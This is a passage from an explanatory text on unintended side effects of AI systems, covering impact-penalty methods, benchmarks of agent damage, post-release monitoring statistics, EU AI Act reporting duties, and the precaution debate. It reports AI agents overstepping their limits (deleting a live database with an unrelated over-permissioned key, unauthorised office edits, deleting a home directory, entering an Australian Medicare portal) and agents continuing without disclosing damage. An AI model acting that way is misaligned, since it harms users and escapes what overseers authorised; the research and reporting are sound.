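Either penalty makes the robot go around the vase, although neither formula refers to vases. But if the weight β were below 0.22, the robot would break the vase despite the penalty. The random goals can also fail, since there is a 1 in 22 chance that none of the four includes an intact vase, and breaking it would then carry no penalty.

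Relative reachability quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Twenty objects that are each either intact or broken have about a million possible states, and the exact method compares every pair of them, or about a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one set of values for each auxiliary goal, so researchers could try it in larger environments.

### Results in SafeLife

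That larger test, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing and are often fragile. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of a game with where they would have been without the agent. Designers are not allowed to use this score in training, because the aim is to find out whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody specified.

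Agents trained only to earn points became good at the game and did a lot of damage. Wainwright and Eckersley also penalized agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A large penalty led agents to do nothing. On levels with "spawners", which produce new cells at random, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners, much as the agent in the restaurant had removed the sushi.

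In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
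| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Wainwright and Eckersley had found that their penalty nearly always reduced performance, but here, surprisingly, the agent sometimes earned more reward with fewer side effects. But on two of the three tasks without spawners, the crude penalty on changed cells prevented more damage, though it also reduced reward more. Near spawners, it usually left the agent with no reward. The main comparison also tested agents on levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

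### Agents with access to files, accounts and databases

Most agents in use today are language models that type commands or operate other software. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a coding agent at a company called PocketOS that was doing a routine job in a test environment in April 2026 when its login details failed to match. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file, and the key had far wider permissions than the job needed. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database and backups of it. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

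Nobody knows how often agents do damage in ordinary use, but controlled tests show how it happens. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified which changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the models made unauthorised changes, such as adding a comment to an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer.

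Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the scoring automatically counted the goal as met. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Every task also contained a trap, so rates in ordinary office work may be lower.

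*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents that do damage while completing a task. In one example, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them twice if it runs again. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the first file. Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without the harm the benchmark tests for.

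The researchers adjusted the wording of each task until an agent caused harm, and kept the tasks where this worked, so these rates don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. (*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a similar search to find realistic, innocent requests that led computer-use agents to behave harmfully.) More worryingly, all the agents in the final test were stronger than the models used to find the tasks, yet they still caused harm most of the time.

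*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% could not be fully reversed. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates the damage as high or critical in nearly 60% of reported incidents. People seldom report trivial mistakes, so both studies probably overstate the typical harm.

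Researchers have adapted impact measures to these agents. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. The other remedies mostly change which actions the agent can take or which of them people can reverse.

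One approach is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a confirmation policy cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Frequent requests for approval also tire users, and Zhong and colleagues note that many users end up approving everything.

Another remedy is to make mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of each command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less. In terms of relative reachability, earlier states stay reachable,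 so the agent does less harm by leaving them. The file system can't undo a password leak or recall a sent email.

Kaya and colleagues' experiment also supports making agents' actions reversible. They gave six small models risky tasks on nine database systems and counted a loss only if the system's own recovery tools couldn't undo it. With default settings, losses ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a copy before deleting a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Loss rates across models ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%, so the choice of database mattered about as much as the choice of model. The set-up made MySQL look worse than it is, and more than half of the losses involved only a backup copy of one table. The worst system lost original data in 11% of trials.

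Restricting the agents' permissions left the loss of original data almost unchanged on four of the systems, partly because an agent with permission to delete individual records can still delete the wrong ones.

### Learning from users after release

Permissions and undo functions work best when people can tell that a change was harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties that help determine which remedy suits each one.

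| Property | Range | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes a pedestrian, or misses a construction worker's hand signal |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Someone can repaint a marked wall but can't restore a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes boxes dirties rugs, which happens often only in homes full of them |
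| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips scratches the wall one time in five |
| Observability | Visible to the agent fully, partly or not at all | A robot detects a scratch but has no information that scratches are bad |
| Exclusivity | Stops the task or doesn't | A car that splashes people still arrives |

One proposal for effects that matter but are not safety-critical is to learn from users after release. The agent starts with no information about side effects. Users report what they dislike, and the agent learns a penalty from the reports. It then picks the plan with the smallest penalty among those that score close enough to the best plan on the main task. The designer sets how much lower the score may be, an allowance called the slack. In the vase example, the best plan scores 0.90. A slack of 0.15 allows any plan that scores at least 0.75, which includes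 going round the vase, so the robot does that after a complaint. A slack of 0.05 would rule out the detour, and the robot would keep breaking vases however many people complained.

This method doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm, and developers don't have to withdraw the product and redesign its main objective. It also handles effects that the agent can reduce but not avoid. Its main drawback is that somebody has to suffer the harm before the agent can learn from it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also accept that it is unsuitable for safety-critical effects, because it puts the main task first. Feedback is also expensive to collect and may be late or biased. For example, a pedestrian splashed by a car is unlikely to know how to complain to its owner or manufacturer.

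Sometimes the user can change the surroundings instead, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. In the example, the owner could move the vase.

### Objections to penalising change

Offsetting is largely a fault of the baseline, and a better one fixes it. Three other objections are harder to answer.

An impact measure can count only changes that appear in the agent's description of the world. If the robot's state recorded its position but not the vase's condition, there would be six states instead of eleven. Breaking the vase would make none of them unreachable, so the robot would go straight through it. Too much detail also causes trouble. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how designers represent it.

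Designers need to record only the vase's condition, not its value, and a camera records many things that nobody thought to list. The method can therefore protect against harms nobody foresaw, which is a real advantage over listing harms. But it gives little protection to things missing from the description. A camera doesn't record a customer's trust or a patient's privacy, and a database agent may have no information about who depends on a table.

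Impact measures can also block useful change, because they penalize good effects as well as bad ones. In Turner and colleagues' small grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and put every auxiliary goal out of reach. The reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough λ stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That is sensible when the harmless plan also changes less, as in the vase example, but it fails when the useful plan is more disruptive. Repairing a city's water supply, for example, changes far more than poisoning a single well.

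Raji and Dobbe object that research on side effects focuses on an agent's actions and overlooks the choices of the people who build and deploy it. They describe a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken over but did not, and investigators named over-reliance on automation among the causes. The danger came partly from giving drivers a system whose limits they did not understand, which a penalty on the car's individual movements would not have changed.

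This gap is clearest with the stepwise baseline, which assumes the agent is already present. A video service could compare each recommendation with showing nothing and find almost no effect, even if years of recommendations left a teenager unable to put the phone down. Raji and Dobbe mention screen addiction among young people as a harm that has so far had little influence on companies' decisions because it carries little legal risk. They add that whoever controls a system sets its priorities. The same people would choose the baseline and the value of λ.

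One reply, proposed by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in 2017, is to use a different baseline and compare the world with one in which nobody ever switches the system on. That would in principle count changes to drivers' habits and teenagers' evenings, but it requires forecasting how a whole society would have developed without the product, and it brings back the incentive to offset. A more practical reply is that impact measures were designed to stop a robot from breaking vases, and people can decide separately whether to have the robot at all. Raji and Dobbe want the communities a system will affect to take part in that decision, with a real opportunity to object.

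## Watching systems after release

Safeguards built into a system miss some harms, which people then have to discover while the system is in use. Post-deployment monitoring means systematically collecting evidence of how the system behaves and what effects it has during that time. It prevents further harm only if someone collects the right signals, notices that something is wrong, works out whether the algorithm caused it, and acts. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of harms would lead to a correction.

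The second step failed with the hospital risk score. The hospital already had the data that would have shown the racial gap, but as far as anyone knows, nobody checked for it until outside researchers did.

### Testing for drift

An operator can monitor a system's inputs (such as patients' ages), its outputs (such as the scores it gives patients) and the outcomes (what later happens to those patients). Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so automatic monitoring mostly looks for drift in them. Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use.

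A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients' ages have changed since it tested an algorithm. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of patients in the test data aged *x* or younger, and *G*(*x*) the share this month. The test looks for the age at which the two shares differ most:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|.

Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance. With *n* patients in each sample, *D* exceeds 1.36 × √(2/*n*) about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With 1,000 patients in each sample, that threshold is 0.061. If half the patients in the test data were 50 or younger but only 42% of this month's patients are, *D* is at least 0.08 and the monitor raises an alarm.

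With 100,000 patients in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.006. A drop from 50% to 49% would then raise an alarm, though it might make no difference to anyone's care. A hospital that ran the test every day on fresh data would also get about 18 false alarms a year for each variable it watched. Sequential tests limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often the data are checked, but they take longer to detect a real change.

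A test on inputs can also miss a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If an insurer starts paying for transport to appointments, sick patients may cost more next year than patients with identical records used to, but the inputs would look the same at first. Tests for change will also miss a harm that has been present since the first day. The racial gap in the risk score was probably as large in the first month as in the last, so a drift monitor would not have detected it.

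Outcomes are more informative, but they arrive late. The risk score predicted a year's spending, so a hospital had to wait a year to check a prediction, and a bank may wait several years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Some outcomes are never known, such as which of the claims a benefits department didn't investigate were false. The algorithm can also change the outcome. If a warning prompts treatment that prevents an illness, the records will contain a warning and no illness, which looks like a false alarm.

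### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

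At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7% of the cases. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would score 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documents, while Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

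The same model also provides an example of drift. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% when COVID-19 arrived. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. The model had not necessarily become worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study counted alerts rather than cases of sepsis, so it could not establish what caused the increase.

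These figures are out of date, because in 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients. Such a model is still hard to check. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the Epic model's accuracy was 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Part of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection. Monitoring that ignores when predictions were made would credit the model for those suspicions.

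### How many cases it takes to notice

Even with complete and prompt data on outcomes, a small rise in a rare harm is hard to detect. Suppose a harm used to occur in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and an update raises this to 1.2. To have an 80% chance of noticing, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, an analyst needs this many cases before the update and the same number after it:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

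Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The formula gives about 4.3 million cases in each group. The analyst then expects 430 harms before the update and 516 after it. The difference of 86 has a standard deviation of about 31, so it is 2.8 standard deviations from zero and the analyst will usually be able to distinguish it from chance. With a tenth as many cases, the analyst would usually miss the increase.

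| Rate before | Rate after | Cases needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |

A chatbot with 100 million uses a day reaches 4.3 million uses in about an hour. A hospital group that scores 200,000 patients a year would need more than 21 years to score that many. A company that supplies an algorithm to many customers can therefore detect harms that no single customer could, provided the customers share their data with it.

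The calculation assumes that the operator records every harm. If the operator records only one in ten, the requirement rises to 43 million cases in each group. The calculation also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. Comparing the months before and after an update can't separate the update's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same weakness. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing sites that received the update with similar sites that did not.

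### Reports from the people affected

Statistical monitoring, like testing before release, misses outcomes that nobody decided to measure, but people who use a system can report anything. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular system be able to report bad experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met some condition.

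Dai and colleagues take as their model VAERS, the American system for reporting illnesses after vaccination. A single report proves little, since some people fall ill after any vaccination by coincidence, so analysts look for an illness that follows one vaccine more often than expected. In 2021 doctors noticed several cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

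Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the database. The two systems differ in what people do with the reports they collect.

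An informal version of their proposal played out in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The complaints spread quickly because the problem affected nearly everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. Accounts of users who developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation did not get as quick a response. Those cases were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the format of the reports also mattered, because Reddit threads and magazine articles told individual stories and didn't show how many people had the same complaint, as likes and reposts on Twitter did.

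The main weakness of reports is that nobody knows how many uses they came from, which is called the denominator problem. Suppose 300 people report dangerous medical advice from version A of a chatbot, and 600 report it from version B. If A has 1 million users and B has 3 million, A has the higher rate, with 3 reports per 10,000 users compared with 2 for B. But if B's users are half as likely as A's to report what they see, B is worse. Dai and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied a ChatGPT forum. Posts about using the chatbot for therapy or companionship grew substantially after May 2024, but without usage data nobody could tell how common such use was.

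An administrator can sometimes get part of the denominator, such as a group's share of applicants, from another source. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but files 40% of the reports of unfair treatment. If everyone is equally likely to report a harm, members of the group suffer it (0.4/0.2) / (0.6/0.8) = 2.7 times as often as other applicants. If members are twice as likely to report, the ratio falls to 1.3. The gap disappears only if they are 2.7 times as likely to report. An earlier method by some of the same researchers similarly sets a limit on how much reporting rates can differ between groups, then tests whether the reports could still have come from a fair system.

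Who collects the reports also matters. OpenAI could correct ChatGPT, but a company can ignore what it learns or keep it secret. A hospital that buys software to write up medical appointments can't correct the software, though it can change how its doctors use it and press the supplier. An outside group can't correct the software or decide how it is used, so it must rely on publicity or the courts. In 2021 Mozilla, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

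### Databases of incidents

Incident databases cover many systems at once. The volunteer-supported AI Incident Database records harms and near misses from submissions that mostly link to news stories, and several reports can describe the same incident. As of 21 September 2026, its newest incident was number 1697 and its newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, so the totals may differ somewhat.

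The five newest entries that day illustrate its biases. Two were about police officers who used a licence-plate system to track women, one was about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and one was about a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan the crime. Only the fifth was clearly about a side effect. Software for writing up a medical appointment had falsely recorded that an Australian patient took psychedelic mushrooms. Deliberate misuse leads to arrests and trials, which journalists cover. New entries can also describe old harms, so a rise in entries need not mean a rise in new harms. One of the police cases had been in the news in October 2022.

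The OECD runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the world's news, which it calls a "media discourse monitor". The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but harm could still have risen. If incidents increased by half while AI news doubled, their share would fall by a quarter. Neither the number of incidents nor their share of AI news measures how often a system causes harm per use.

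A third project, described in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, adds a measure of severity. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident on 13 types of harm, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the ratings reflect the biases of the reports. MIT also warns that the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

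That gap affects all three projects, because slow harms involve no event for journalists to describe. The databases show that a kind of harm can happen, and they supply examples to tools such as RiskLens. They don't show how common the harm is, and a search that finds no incidents is poor evidence that a system is safe.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so a supplier of car-charging software might have to look for overloads caused by its competitors' software as well as its own. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by the police, which would make predictive policing harder to monitor.

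Each provider must write a monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a standard template, but the European Union's amendments of July 2026 require only guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the template will be voluntary so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, plans in different formats will be harder to compare.

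Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

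| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. These rules suit sudden failures. If a harm is slow or statistical, a provider that isn't looking for it may not become aware of it, and the reporting deadlines may never start to run. Article 72 therefore matters more for unforeseen effects than the deadlines do.

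Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* explains that the July amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and both articles come after those sections. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those rules do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

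The exemption for systems released before those rules start, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, seems to cover monitoring too. On a literal reading, a company that released a hiring system in late 2026 would have no enforceable duty to monitor it unless it later changed the design significantly. So although Articles 72 and 73 are in force, they probably have little effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in the summer of 2026 that several countries had also not appointed the authorities that would receive reports, and that the Commission had published only draft guidance on Article 73.

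### A late report in Australia

A case from 2026 shows how long each step can take without such duties. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the agent was an internal model in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It affected a real system even though it was not a deployed product in the usual sense. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

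Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 days |
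| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials have been informed | 4 days |

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the incident. It had records of what its agent did, but found the incident only during a review of billions of past runs. That review followed a separate incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency checked once a day. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

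In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Europe's rule allowing incomplete first reports addresses this reason for waiting. Article 73 would not have covered the case because the model was not on the market. A similar 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, but would not have affected the first 54 days.

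The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review in November. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes the outcome as mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or starting date.

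### Objections to relying on monitoring

Monitoring can invade people's privacy. A company that looks for harm in chatbot conversations has to process some very personal text. Analysing the text by machine partly addresses this problem. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, sorts conversations into clusters and has a language model label each cluster, so staff can study patterns of use without reading every conversation. Voluntary reports are less intrusive because people choose what to submit.

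Checking whether a system discriminates by race requires data on race. The European Union's July amendments permit companies to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Organisations that merely use a system are allowed to do this but not required to. The amendments remove an excuse for not checking, but organisations that would rather not know about bias can still choose not to check.

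Monitoring also costs money, and independent monitors have trouble raising it. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now defunct browser extension that checked whether Uber had underpaid its couriers. Some monitoring is cheap, such as comparing scores with diagnoses that a hospital already holds, but following patients for years is expensive. A reasonable rule would require the cheap comparisons for every system and the expensive studies only for systems that can do serious damage.

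Voluntary reports may be too few, biased or dishonest. People who don't know that an algorithm ranked them can't complain about it, and organised groups can flood a system with false complaints. Dai and colleagues accept both points and argue that only real trials will show how serious these problems are. In the meantime, operators could also check a random sample of ordinary uses. They could use the reports to decide which harms to look for and the sample to estimate how often those harms occur, which reports alone can't show. If they found no cases of a reported harm in the sample, they could use the rule of three to put an upper limit on its rate.

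The most serious objection to monitoring is that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. In the earlier example, 86 extra people are harmed before the analyst has an 80% chance of noticing, whether that takes an hour with the chatbot or 21 years with the hospital group. Any delay in the data adds to this total. At 100 million uses a day, the same small rise harms another 2,000 people each day the operator waits.

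Defenders of monitoring can reply that nobody can prevent an effect that nobody foresaw, and that without monitoring the harm would continue indefinitely. This is persuasive for harms that people can repair, such as a wrongly suspended payment, but much less so for deaths, because dozens more people would die before even a perfect monitor could reliably detect so small a rise.

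## Holding back or trying and correcting

Even good monitoring may detect a harm only after some people have suffered it, so whoever controls a new algorithm has to decide how many people to expose while its effects are still uncertain. One policy is to expose nobody until the developer has ruled out serious harm. Another is to release the algorithm, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong.

### Collingridge's dilemma

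In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained why the choice is hard. Early in a technology's life people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The knowledge usually comes late because the effects become evident only once people deploy the technology widely, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes.

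Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that made refrigerators safe from fire, illustrate both halves of the dilemma. Andrews recounts that a division of General Motors had patents on them by 1930. Stopping them then would have been easy, but nobody had a reason to, since scientists didn't confirm that the ozone layer existed until 1931. They discovered in 1974 that the gases were destroying it. By then the world's supply of chilled food and medicine relied on them, and governments took until 1987 to agree on a treaty to phase out the worst ones.

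Software is easier to change than a refrigerator, but people and businesses come to depend on it too. In 2006, Facebook launched its Newsfeed, which uses an algorithm to choose what each user sees. When hoaxes and hate speech spread through it, the company could have rewritten the algorithm, but it made piecemeal corrections instead because the feed brought in users and revenue.

Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the cost of fixing a mistaken decision its "control cost", and wanted decision-makers to keep this cost low and alternatives open. For example, the benefits department with the fraud model could keep enough trained staff to assess claims by hand. Their salaries would reduce the savings from the model, but the department would be able to switch the model off. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge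 did not say how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them any influence.

### The case for holding back

Precaution concerns whether people should use a new technology at all yet, while ordinary risk management concerns how widely they should use it and under what rules. Developers can't rule out every harm, so the defensible version of precaution requires them to show only that severe, irreversible harm is very unlikely or limited in size. The main argument for this requirement is that a company can still release a technology later if it holds it back now, but can't undo a death the technology causes.

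Precaution can also prevent harms that nobody has thought of. From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in thousands of children, although animal trials had shown no such effect. In the United States, Andrews reports, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application to sell it, and none of them was satisfied with the data. They delayed approval until the applicant gave up. The reviewers could prevent birth defects without predicting them because inadequate evidence of safety was enough reason to withhold approval.

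Holding back can also harm people. Thalidomide later proved useful against leprosy and a bone marrow cancer, so a permanent ban would have hurt patients with those diseases. Steen and colleagues likewise argue that not using an algorithm may do more harm than using it.

### The case for trial and error

Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a critic of precaution, argued that people who must know how everything will turn out "can't do anything new at all" (*Trial Without Error*, 1979). The first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because people have learned from the failures, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

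Wildavsky also thought that precaution could make surprises worse. Possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so ruling them out one by one is very expensive. Small firms can't afford it, which leaves the risks with a few large organisations that tend to respond in the same way. If something unexpected then happens, the damage is greater, and society has already spent the resources it needs to respond. This part of the argument bears most directly on unforeseen effects, because money spent ruling out harms goes to the ones people can name.

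In the letter he still called for a balance, with protection against the most likely or most dangerous harms. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that if the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But according to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*iterated a preference for anticipation only when people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. The two tests conflict in the hardest case, an irreversible harm that nobody can predict, because the first test calls for anticipation and the second for resilience.

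The book's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wildavsky inferred that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short argues that many of these "new" hazards are old ones scientists only recently discovered, and that some of the gain in safety comes from public-health monitoring by activist governments.

Short's other objection is that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffers the harms. Katzman, reviewing the book in *Searching for Safety*, agreed with most of it but thought that technologies are least acceptable when they help many people at the expense of a few victims, and therefore wanted courts to compensate the victims. Surprisingly for an advocate of recovery, Wildavsky was hostile to the liability law of the time.

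### What correction depends on

Trial and error protects people only if they notice a harm soon, can trace it to its cause and can reverse it. The harm must also be limited, and it should fall on people who accepted the trial. Each of these conditions has gone unmet in practice.

Researchers had been collecting relevant observations of the atmosphere since 1957, but the data were of little help until somebody had the right hypothesis. The observations confirmed the damage from chlorofluorocarbons only in 1975, about 40 years after the gases came into wide use.

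Thalidomide's harm was hard to recognise because families and their doctors did not know that others were seeing the same malformations, and the manufacturer ignored early reports from doctors. The drug stayed on sale in most countries until about 1961. Newsfeed's effects are even harder to establish. Andrews blames social media algorithms for spurring extreme partisanship and violence, but also notes that behavioural research has identified only modest negative effects. A company that can't tell how much of a problem its algorithm caused won't know how much correcting the algorithm would help.

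A company can withdraw a model within a day if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Even when withdrawal is possible, it only prevents further harm. The ban on thalidomide did nothing for the children the drug had already harmed, and the ozone hole, though somewhat smaller, persists decades after the Montreal Protocol.

The usual way to limit the size of a harm is to start small. Drug companies test on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, and then follow patients after the drug goes on sale. Social media companies, by contrast, run local trials only to check that a product works technically and then launch it at scale, according to Andrews. But small trials miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. A trial with one car would never reveal that seven cars overload two chargers. Keeping a system from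 the public doesn't always contain it either, as the Medicare breach showed.

The children harmed by thalidomide could not have consented to the risk, and patients can't consent to the use of a risk score they have never heard of.

### When an experiment on the public is acceptable

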